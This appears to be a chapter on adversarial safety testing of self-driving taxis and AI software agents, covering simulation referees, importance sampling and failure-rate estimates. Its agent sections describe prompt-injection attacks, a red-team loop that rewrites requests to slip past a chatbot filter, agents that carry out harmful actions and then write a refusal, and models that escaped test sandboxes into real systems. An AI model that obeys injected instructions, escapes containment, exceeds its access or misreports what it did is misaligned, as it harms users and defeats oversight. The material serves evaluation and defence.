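An avoidability test can also miss bad driving. Suppose the taxi comes round a bend at 80 km/h and a stationary queue appears 30 metres ahead. The taxi reacts in half a second, brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the last car at 50 km/h, about a second and a half after the queue came into view. If the referee rewinds by two seconds and substitutes a driver with the same reaction time, that driver starts at 80 km/h just before the queue appears and crashes in the same way, so the referee records the crash as unavoidable.

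If the referee goes back six seconds instead, a careful driver has time to slow to 65 km/h before the bend and stops about half a metre short of the queue. The taxi's mistake was driving too fast for how far it could see, and the shorter rewind hid that. The replay by Xiao and colleagues misses this kind of mistake too, because the model driver takes on the tested car's path and speed.

Nishiyama and colleagues kept the rewind interval short because an earlier restart could change the whole trip. If the taxi restarts a minute before the crash, it may reach the bend after the queue has cleared and avoid the crash by luck.

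The referee can deal with both problems by rewinding one second at a time and recording the last moment from which the reference still avoids the crash. The taxi's behaviour before that moment then needs checking against the requirements, including whether its speed suited what it could see. Crashes close to the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable are particularly informative, and *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a search for near misses and almost-avoidable collisions. The company should also keep the unavoidable crashes on file, since a taxi that hits something at 20 km/h has still done better than one that hits it at 50.

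### Crashes with the same cause

Rempe and colleagues use a standard program to sort crashes into ten groups by the other vehicle's heading and its position relative to the tested car at impact. People then label the groups, for example "head on" or "behind". Crashes from behind were the most likely to be unavoidable, often because the following driver was negligent.

From the groups, the team could see that the planner had a basic defect, which was that it could not change lanes. Most of the head-on and rear-end crashes happened under every combination of settings the team tried, and adjusting the settings helped only with other crashes. On difficult scenes set aside for testing, the adjustment reduced the crash rate from 68.6% to 51.4%, but it raised the rate in ordinary traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. When the team gave the planner separate settings for dangerous situations, the crash rate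 was 54.3% on the difficult scenes and 4.6% in ordinary traffic.

Grouping crashes by the angle of impact can still mislead. One fault in the taxi's braking software might cause both rear-end and side collisions, while two head-on crashes might have different causes. Repairing one fault and replaying every crash on the list is more reliable. The crashes that no longer happen probably shared that cause, though the referee should check that the repair didn't prevent them just by changing the taxi's timing.

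### Rewarding the adversary for responsibility and novelty

Sorting crashes afterwards wastes the simulator time spent on the useless ones. The red team can instead change the adversary's reward. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, but it tended to find unavoidable crashes and to find similar ones repeatedly. Typically, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

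One method uses the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules to find crashes for which the car was responsible. It classifies the car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper, and a crash earns the full reward only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a crash after 50 steps earns the full reward if the car behaved improperly in at least six of them.

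They trained one adversary with the old reward and one with the new, and sampled 1,000 trips from each. With the old reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of crash, while with the new one it had behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and for more than a quarter of the trip in most of them. In one crash, sensor errors made the car drive straight into a pedestrian. Under the rules as used here, behaviour counts as improper only once a collision is imminent, so this reward would also miss the taxi that took the bend too fast.

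The adversary also receives a separate reward, which is larger the more a crash differs from those already on its list. To measure the difference between two crashes, the program divides their paths into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. If three pairs of centres are 1, 2 and 6 metres apart, the crashes differ by 3 metres. This discourages copies, but a pedestrian who crosses from the left and one who crosses from the right may expose the same fault on very different paths.

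### Regret

Another reward needs no driving rules at all. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, let an adversary build courses for two programs, the system and a rival. The adversary's reward is the regret, meaning the rival's score minus the system's:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{rival}) - U(\text{system})$$

Suppose a delivery robot can score up to 100 points for reaching an exit quickly. The table compares regret with a simpler reward, the negative of the robot's score.

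| Course | System | Rival | Simple reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty hall | 95 | 96 | −95 | 1 |
| Maze with one way through | 10 | 80 | −10 | 70 |

The simple reward is highest when the exit is walled off, so an adversary trained on it learns to build impossible courses. When the reward is regret, an impossible course scores zero because the rival fails too, and an easy one scores close to zero because both succeed. To score well, the adversary has to find a course that is hard for the system but solvable.

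Dennis and colleagues used regret to train systems. They proved that a system that minimises its worst regret will succeed wherever success is possible, provided that success is worth clearly more than failure and that some single strategy succeeds in all those cases. A red team can use the same reward to test a finished system by leaving the system unchanged and training only the adversary and the rival.

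In practice, the regret estimate is the rival's best score over several attempts minus the system's average score. This reduces noise in the adversary's training, but the estimate can be positive even when the two programs are equally good. If the system scores 0, 10, 10 and 20 in the maze, its average is 10. An identical rival with the same four results has a best score of 20, so the adversary earns 10 points.

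Regret also depends on the choice of rival. If the rival learned from the same pictures as the system and both overlook glass doors, a course with a glass door produces no regret, even though a person would get through easily. Regret can be too high as well, because the adversary and the rival train towards the same goal. If the adversary always puts the exit behind the left of two identical doors, the rival can learn this pattern and score well, while the system has to guess. The red team should move the exit behind the right-hand door and run the rival again before it reports the course as an avoidable failure.

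## Testing AI software agents

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to do a job on a computer. It reads files, web pages and messages, and uses tools such as a browser or a payment system. Suppose the taxi company uses one to handle refunds. The agent reads passengers' emails, looks up their trips, pays refunds of up to €50 and writes a weekly summary for the company's public website.

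Tests of software agents follow the same steps as tests of physical systems, but the environment is text, and outsiders can write some of it. A red team needs a lorry to test how a self-driving taxi responds to one in its path, but anyone with an email address can send text to an agent that handles refunds. The laws of physics don't limit what that text can say. A language model also receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it has to distinguish its operator's instructions from sentences that are merely part of an email.

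Attackers target AI agents through prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as placing instructions in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. For example, an email might refer to an approval that nobody gave. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases won't help much against that, because a forged approval reads like a real one.

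### What the red team may rewrite

A red team that could rewrite everything could change the refund agent's task to "pay everyone €50" and then report that the agent had paid everyone €50. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenART Arena*, rule this out by fixing the task and the safety conditions before the attack starts. In one of their examples, the agent has to publish a weekly report on changes to a company's cloud platform without exposing protected records. The red team can't alter that task or the program that checks for leaks. It may change only eight parts of what the agent sees:

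- the working files
- the agent's standing instructions
- its "skills", which are written procedures for a type of job
- its tools
- its connections to outside services
- the recent conversation
- its current plan
- its long-term memory

The attacker and the agent run in separate containers (isolated computing environments), linked only by a filter. The attacker can't break the limits, even by accident, because the filter passes a change only if the agent has the part being changed, the change goes to an authorised place and the result is valid.

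The attacker is a program built on a language model. It divides an attack into steps that depend on one another, tries a sequence, and receives a score from the checking program. Steps that improved on the best score so far become more likely in later rounds. The attacker also saves the best attack of each kind, so it doesn't keep refining a single attack.

Chen, Wang and colleagues built 10,513 scenarios and tested five language models in 15 agent programs, which give a model its tools and memory. The attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if both a checking program and a second language model confirmed it. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 59.2% of cases, and attacks on the other four models in 88% to 95%.

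The attack success rate also depended on the agent program. With GPT-5.5, it ranged from 61% in Aider to 100% in OpenCode. Aider may not be safer, though, because it also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, and an agent that gives up halfway has fewer chances to leak anything. Still, a model's test results in one program may not hold when a company uses it in another.

The tasks are long, with a median of 97 tool calls, and this affects what the tests find. An attacker who could change all the authorised parts did only about two percentage points better than one who could change only the instructions in the simplest scenarios, but about 17 points better in the most complex. The agent typically took 37 actions between first reading altered material and first doing something unsafe. In some cases it checked a document for confidential content early on, but didn't check again when equivalent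 content turned up later in a file it trusted. A test that stopped ten actions after the agent read the altered material would miss most of these failures.

These limits allow the attacker more access than a real one would usually have. A passenger can write to the refund agent's inbox but can't normally edit its memory. The extra access made little difference with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where an attacker restricted to the working files succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.7% for one who could use all eight parts. A bigger reservation is that the scenarios test mainly for leaks of confidential material, and the task description isn't allowed to name the protected files or contain warnings such as "do not". The agent has to recognise from the files themselves what is confidential. A user who said plainly which records to keep private might see fewer leaks.

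### Replaying prepared attacks

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and marked the places in each where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as an inbox, a calendar invitation or a product review. They model both indirect attacks, in which the user is honest and a third party plants the instructions, and direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker.

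An automated red team had up to ten rounds to develop each attack against one agent based on GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the successful attacks and replayed them unchanged against the other agents. The table shows the percentage of attacks that worked across 1,998 indirect and 1,878 direct tasks.

| Agent program | Model | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
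| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |

When the researchers asked for the same harmful actions directly, without the prepared attacks, nearly all the agents refused. Those agents would have passed a test that used only direct requests.

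Both studies tested OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. Indirect attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time in DTap, while OpenART's attacker succeeded 85.6% of the time. The tasks and the permitted changes differed, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to one cause. But OpenART's attacker could practise on the agent it was attacking, whereas DTap's attacks were developed against a different agent. DTap's figures are therefore fair for comparing agents, but they probably seriously underestimate what a determined attacker could do to any of them.

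DTap also shows why the referee should judge an agent by its actions and ignore its account of them. Some agents carried out the harmful action and then wrote a refusal, so a referee who read only the final message would have recorded a pass. DTap's checking programs look at the state of the service afterwards, for example whether PayPal processed the payment.

### Attempts as a limit

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

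$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker sending 20 emails a day would make 100 attempts in five days. A success rate therefore means little unless the adversary model includes the number of attempts the red team gets.

A few developers' safety reports now give results for more than one number of attempts. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 included a test by the security firm Gray Swan, summarised in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The news site VentureBeat reported a test in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a newer benchmark. The last column of the table applies the formula to the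 single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The real rates are all lower than the formula predicts, mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, and an attack works half the time on four of them and never on the other 96. The average success rate for one attempt is 2%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly broken the four weak tasks and none of the others, so the rate is 4%, while the formula predicts 87%. As long as the attempts on each task are independent, differences between tasks can only lower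 the rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 seem to fit this pattern. They stay fairly close to the formula for ten attempts and fall far below it by 100, presumably because attacks on the remaining tasks hardly ever work.

Attempts also resemble one another. A model that ignored an email once will probably ignore a hundred copies of it, so the copies are not a hundred independent attempts.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure may have a much better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The measured success rate can then be higher than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and the company should measure the success rate at the number of attempts it cares about.

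The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on their situation. Somebody who targets one company's refund agent can keep trying until the company notices, so a rule that blocks a sender after five strange emails is part of the defence. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 people with similar agents gets only one attempt per person, but can still expect about 20 successes if each attempt has a 0.2% chance of working.

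Attack success rates also vary greatly with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. On the screen-based test, additional safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar contrast for OpenAI's model. Attacks typed into a chat rarely succeeded, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The refund agent's owner needs the rate for this second kind of attack, because the agent reads outside content all day.

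Buyers can't always get such figures. VentureBeat compared documents from four developers, covering models up to the spring of 2026, and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. On the newer benchmark, Schneier quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0% for Opus 5. These numbers come from Anthropic's own report, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) claims similar or better results for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

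### Public competitions

A company's own red team can think of only a limited number of attacks, so some organisers invite the public to try. Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a large competition of this kind in 2025. In a later one, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer, so that a user who read only that answer would not find out.

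The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attempt. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000, so even a 0.5% rate means about 100 successes.

Such percentages are hard to compare with those from an automated attacker. They include beginners' first tries and many variations on bad ideas, and they depend on which models the participants chose to attack. A defender learns more from how well attacks transfer. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. As with the Go programs, an attacker could therefore practise on a publicly available model first, without alerting the taxi company.

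Organisers can turn successful attacks into a benchmark, but developers can tune their models to it, as with any test set. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Later models will presumably do the same on the new one. The number of failed attempts also matters less than who made them. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these attacks, commented on a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thought that training had made the attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failures gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

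### Red and blue programs in a loop

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have one program attack a system and another repair it, in alternating turns. Neither program may retrain its language model or keep memories from one round to the next. Only the system under attack changes between rounds, so any improvement must be in that system.

The first target was a web application for pharmacies with ten known security flaws. In each round, the red program could probe the running application for up to 30 turns and then write a report on what it had broken. The blue program could read the report, edit the source code and restart the application. A repair counted only if the attack now failed and the application still worked.

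The second condition proved important. For comparison, the researchers ran a group of cooperating programs without a red team. In up to 60% of cases, these "fixed" a flaw by breaking the service, for example by deleting a file it needed. The blue program that received the red team's reports never broke the service, and after five rounds it had properly repaired nine of the ten flaws. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reports, which showed the blue program exactly where to look. The red-blue loop also used 18% less computing, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

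The second target was a filter that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot. The red program could rewrite each request up to 30 times to get it past the filter. The blue program then analyzed the successful versions and added rules to the filter. The researchers tested the updated filter on harmless requests to check that it didn't simply block everything, and it wrongly blocked very few.

The filter stopped none of the red program's attacks at first and 45% by the fourth round. By then, successful attacks took 11 attempts on average, up from 1.5. Because the red program moved last, the 45% figure is more realistic than one from replaying old attacks. It is still modest, since more than half of the requests got through.

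The first version of the filter blocked 96% of the prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the last version blocked 99%. Anyone who relied on that collection would have thought the filter was nearly finished before the first repair.

Neither target was an agent, and ten flaws in one application are a small sample. But the most expensive round of the filter experiment would have cost only about $4 at ordinary prices, so the taxi company could run such a loop after every update to its refund agent and save its human testers for attacks the program doesn't find.

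### Keeping the test inside the test

A software agent can escape its test environment by exploiting a mistake in the network settings and other software that contain it, whereas a driverless taxi on a closed track is held in by a physical fence. The risk is highest when the test asks the agent to break into computers, since the same skill may get it out.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes this case and three others with Claude models. The Claude models had reached the internet during tests that involved another company's test environment, and had gained unauthorised access to the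 real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic found its incidents only because the OpenAI case prompted it to search the records of earlier tests, and it has urged other developers to do the same. It also became less confident in its safety assessment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the incidents as the reason for raising the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low".

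In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. The company reported minimal real-world impact and said it was trying to publish such accounts more often, without waiting for the next model.

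Developers also test directly whether a model will escape its test environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic used a deliberately weakened environment to give its models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The right behaviour was usually to fail the task, which an ordinary test of ability would count against the model.

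The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Unlike a taxi, which brakes the same way for a dummy as for a real pedestrian, an agent that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use.

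The company can test the refund agent on copies of its systems, as the DTap and RvB researchers did. The copy of the payment system should move only pretend money, the passengers should be invented, and the passwords should work nowhere else. The test computers should have no internet connection, and somebody outside the test should watch for attempts to send traffic out. Every simplification in the copy gives the agent another clue that it is in a test, so the company should also compare the agent's behavior there with records of its real work.

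## What a passed test supports

Suppose the red team has finished its forty hours in the simulator and the taxi hasn't hit anyone. The company now has to decide what to write about this in its assurance case.

### Wording the claim

A weak claim would be: "Our taxi passed independent red-team testing and is safe around pedestrians." Nobody can check this, because it leaves out what the red team could do and how hard it tried. A sound claim about the same test might read:

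> In March, four outside engineers tested version 4.2 of the taxi's driving software in simulated daytime driving on dry streets inside the ring road. They could place up to two parked vans and one pedestrian moving at up to 6 m/s. In 40 hours they ran 20,000 trips, most of them chosen by a trained adversary. The taxi hit no pedestrian whom the model driver would have avoided. The same search had found nine such collisions in version 4.1.

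The red team found no failure of this kind within these limits and with this much effort. The taxi may still hit pedestrians in the rain, and it may hit one on a dry day in a situation that a better search would have found.

The sentence about version 4.1 is important, though easy to omit, because a red team that finds nothing may have tested a good taxi or may be bad at searching. The team's success against an earlier version makes poor searching a less likely explanation, as it did for DARPA's helicopter. If there is no earlier version, engineers can plant ten known faults in a copy of the software. If the planted faults resemble real ones, a team that finds only two of them has probably missed most of the real ones too.

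For ordinary computer programs, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly proposes estimating the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no better search tool. A 40-hour search therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can search for 4,000 hours.

### From the test to the street

A buyer also can't infer from the sound claim how often the taxi will fail in use. If an adversary causes failures on 40 of 1,000 trips, the test failure rate is 4%, but the rate in use is probably far lower, because the adversary arranged the dangerous situations on purpose. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that testing only the worst cases gives a different failure rate from random sampling.

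Importance sampling converts one rate into the other by giving each failure a weight. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the estimate in a form equivalent to

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of trips, and $f_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ ended in a failure and 0 otherwise. That trip has probability $p_i$ in ordinary traffic and $q_i$ in the test. If the adversary made a trip a thousand times more likely than it is in ordinary traffic, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

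Suppose the taxi fails only when a cyclist swerves into its path from behind a parked van. In ordinary traffic, a cyclist swerves on one trip in 10,000, and a van is in the way on one trip in 20. The adversary makes the cyclist swerve on half of all trips and places the van on two fifths. The first ratio is 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, and the second is 0.05/0.4, or 1/8. Everything else happens as often as usual, so the weight is the product of the two ratios, 1/40,000 or 0.000025. With 40 such failures in 1,000 trips, the estimate is

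$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{40 \times 0.000025}{1{,}000} = 0.000001$$

or one failure in a million trips. A direct calculation gives the same answer. About 200 of the test trips had both a swerving cyclist and a van, and the taxi failed on 40 of them, or one in five. In ordinary traffic, both occur together on one trip in 200,000, and a fifth of that is one in a million.

With 40 failures, the statistical uncertainty is modest, and the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 1.3 in a million. To see 40 failures in ordinary simulated traffic, the company would need about 40 million trips. If it ran only 100,000, it would have a 90% chance of seeing none and might conclude that the taxi never fails. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, warn about this kind of underestimate. They report that their version of importance sampling was over 600 times as efficient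 as plain sampling for a program that recognises traffic signs.

### How the estimate goes wrong

The weights depend on the company's model of ordinary traffic, which usually comes from recorded data or expert judgement, as Delecki and colleagues note. If the model puts the rate of cyclists swerving at one trip in 10,000 but the real rate is one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten in a million. The test would still produce 40 failures in 1,000 trips, so its results would not reveal the mistake.

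The model can also be wrong about how often events occur together. The calculation above treats the cyclist and the van as independent, but cyclists often swerve because a van is blocking their way. If there is a van every time a cyclist swerves, the true rate is 20 in a million, even though both individual frequencies were correct.

A third problem is failures the adversary wasn't looking for. Suppose an error in the taxi's map also causes a crash on one trip in 100,000, whatever the cyclist and the van do. The true failure rate is then about 11 in a million, but 1,000 test trips have a 99% chance of missing the map error, in which case the estimate stays at one in a million. If the error does cause a crash in the test, it may be on an uneventful trip. Such trips are rarer in the test than in ordinary traffic, so this single crash would have a weight of about 3 and raise the estimate to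 over 3,000 in a million. Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but here nearly every individual estimate would be badly wrong.

Even that average is right only if the adversary has some chance of producing every failure possible in ordinary traffic. If the adversary can't open the door of a parked car, the estimate leaves out crashes with car doors. Weng and colleagues therefore note that the testers still have to run some obviously safe, normal trips. The company should also test a separate random sample of ordinary trips, which may reveal a common fault that the adversary missed.

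### Testing cars in adversarial traffic

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed importance sampling for driving over several years. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated unsafe cut-ins and estimated that 1,000 miles of their test contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. Their method covered only one manoeuvre by one other car. In longer trips with more cars, each trip's weight becomes a product of hundreds of likelihood ratios, and a few trips can dominate the estimate.

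Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by adjusting only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. In their simulated motorway traffic, nearly all cars drive as people did in recordings from Michigan. Every second, the program takes each manoeuvre a nearby car might make and, like the method of Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, multiplies its ordinary probability by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car with the highest total, while the others drive normally.

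The tests used two simulated cars, one based on standard traffic models and one trained by trial and error. Each test covered 400 metres of driving.

| | Standard models | Trained car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between crashes | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Tests needed in ordinary simulated traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed in adversarial traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reported speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

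The trained car's unweighted crash rate in the adversarial tests was 4.6%. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed in about one test in 6 million, so the unweighted rate would overstate the crash rate in use by a factor of almost 300,000.

To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran both cars in ordinary simulated traffic until the crash rate estimates were as precise as the weighted ones. The two sets of crash rates agreed. For the trained car, the rates also agreed for each of the five types of crash, such as the tested car hitting another from behind. The estimates were precise only to within about 30% either way, but the agreement is still impressive after a correction of this size.

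This shows that the conversion works inside the simulator, but not that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The recordings covered motorways in dry weather and daylight, and the simulated speeds and gaps matched them well. But the simulated drivers chose their manoeuvres independently of one another, once a second, and never braked harder than 4 m/s². If a car crashes only when the driver ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or more, its estimated crash rate is zero. The comparison of the two cars with American drivers, who have a motorway crash about every 479,000 miles, is therefore much less certain than the speed-up.

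Later work has addressed part of this. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars with a method that learns only from the critical moments of a trip. They tested a real automated car instead of a simulated one, on motorway and urban test tracks, but the surrounding traffic was still simulated. They reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which uses the same approach, reports that its model of ordinary traffic produces a realistic rate and mix of crashes. Checking this model matters more than using a real car, because the weights depend on it.

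A large speed-up in testing doesn't necessarily mean a better method. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) found a speed-up about 300 times smaller for near misses than for crashes, probably because importance sampling saves more work when the event is rarer. Feng and colleagues also got a larger speed-up when testing the safer of their two cars.

### When nothing fails

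If the taxi never fails, there is nothing to weight. The company can still say something about the failure rate if it chose the trips at random. If the taxi failed on 1% of trips, the chance of 300 independent trips without a failure would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. After 300 clean trips, the company can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, to claim a rate below $\epsilon$ when accepting a probability $\beta$ of being wrong, it needs

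$$N \geq \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

clean trips. Weng and colleagues use this condition for tests that start from randomly chosen situations. For small rates it comes to roughly $3/\epsilon$ trips at 95% confidence, so a claim of less than one failure in a million trips takes three million of them.

A red team's trips are neither random nor independent, so the formula doesn't apply to them. If the team tries 300 slightly different strips of tape on the same stop sign, it learns little more than it would from a few. Passing 300 very different attacks, each aimed at a suspected weakness, may be more reassuring than passing 300 random trips, but no formula converts the red team's effort into a failure rate. The company should report the two kinds of trips separately and give a failure rate only for the random ones.

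### Kinds of failure seen only once

A company that has found some failures will want to know how many kinds it hasn't seen yet. Suppose 2,000 random trips produced 14 failures with six different causes. Three causes occurred six, three and two times, and the other three occurred once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip shows a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips:

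$$\frac{3}{2{,}000} = 0.15\%$$

The company should therefore expect a new kind of failure about once in 670 trips. Three of the 2,000 trips had a failure whose cause appeared on no other trip. If the trips had come in a different order, the last one would have shown something new only if it was one of those three.

*STADS* (2018) uses a statistical method to estimate the chance that fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs, will reveal something new. According to the paper, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. If fuzzing has found no errors, testers can instead count the pieces of the program's code that the inputs run. An error they haven't seen would count as something new, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an error.

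This bound can be far too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) fuzzed Freetype2, a program for displaying fonts, for 24 hours. By then, 425 pieces of code had run exactly once, so the formula predicted about 425 discoveries if the number of runs doubled. Only 58 of the additional runs reached new code. One unusual input can run hundreds of pieces of code together, and the formula counts each one separately. When Lee and Böhme treated pieces that always run together as a single piece, the prediction fell to 59.

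An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but one that is too low can lead a company to stop testing early. Estimates come out too low when the search adapts. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and make variations of them. Suppose an error sits behind two checks, and a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both. Once the fuzzer has an input that passes the first check, its variations might reach the error one time in 1,000. The counts from the early runs then come from a much weaker search than the current one.

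Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk in adaptive searches. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the permitted level might have needed to run the search orders of magnitude longer. They proposed new estimators, but the problem remains unsolved. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators for adaptive searches on eight programs, one was at least 100 times too low for every program, and the other two were typically dozens of times too high.

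Most of the driving adversaries that learn from earlier trips have the same problem. A red team can avoid it by running a final batch of random trips that nobody adjusts in response to the results, and applying the Good–Turing formula only to that batch.

### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A software agent might be tested on 1,000 emails and then handle millions in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the smaller test to predict behavior at the larger scale. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal once may produce a harmful answer the next time. The researchers therefore measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did.

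They then looked at how $p$, the highest probability among $n$ prompts, grows with $n$. They assumed that $-\log p$ is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 each time $n$ grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75. The company measures the first two columns and forecasts the others.

| Prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
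| Highest probability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |

The real method fits this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The researchers tried it on prompts asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but across all test sizes the average error was about a factor of 50. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

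The forecast is still useful for deciding whether to worry, even with an error as large as a factor of ten. Without it, a company that sees no harmful answers in 900 prompts has only the rule for clean random trips, which can't rule out a rate of one harmful answer in 300. With the forecast, the company can learn that some of the next 90,000 prompts will probably produce harmful answers.

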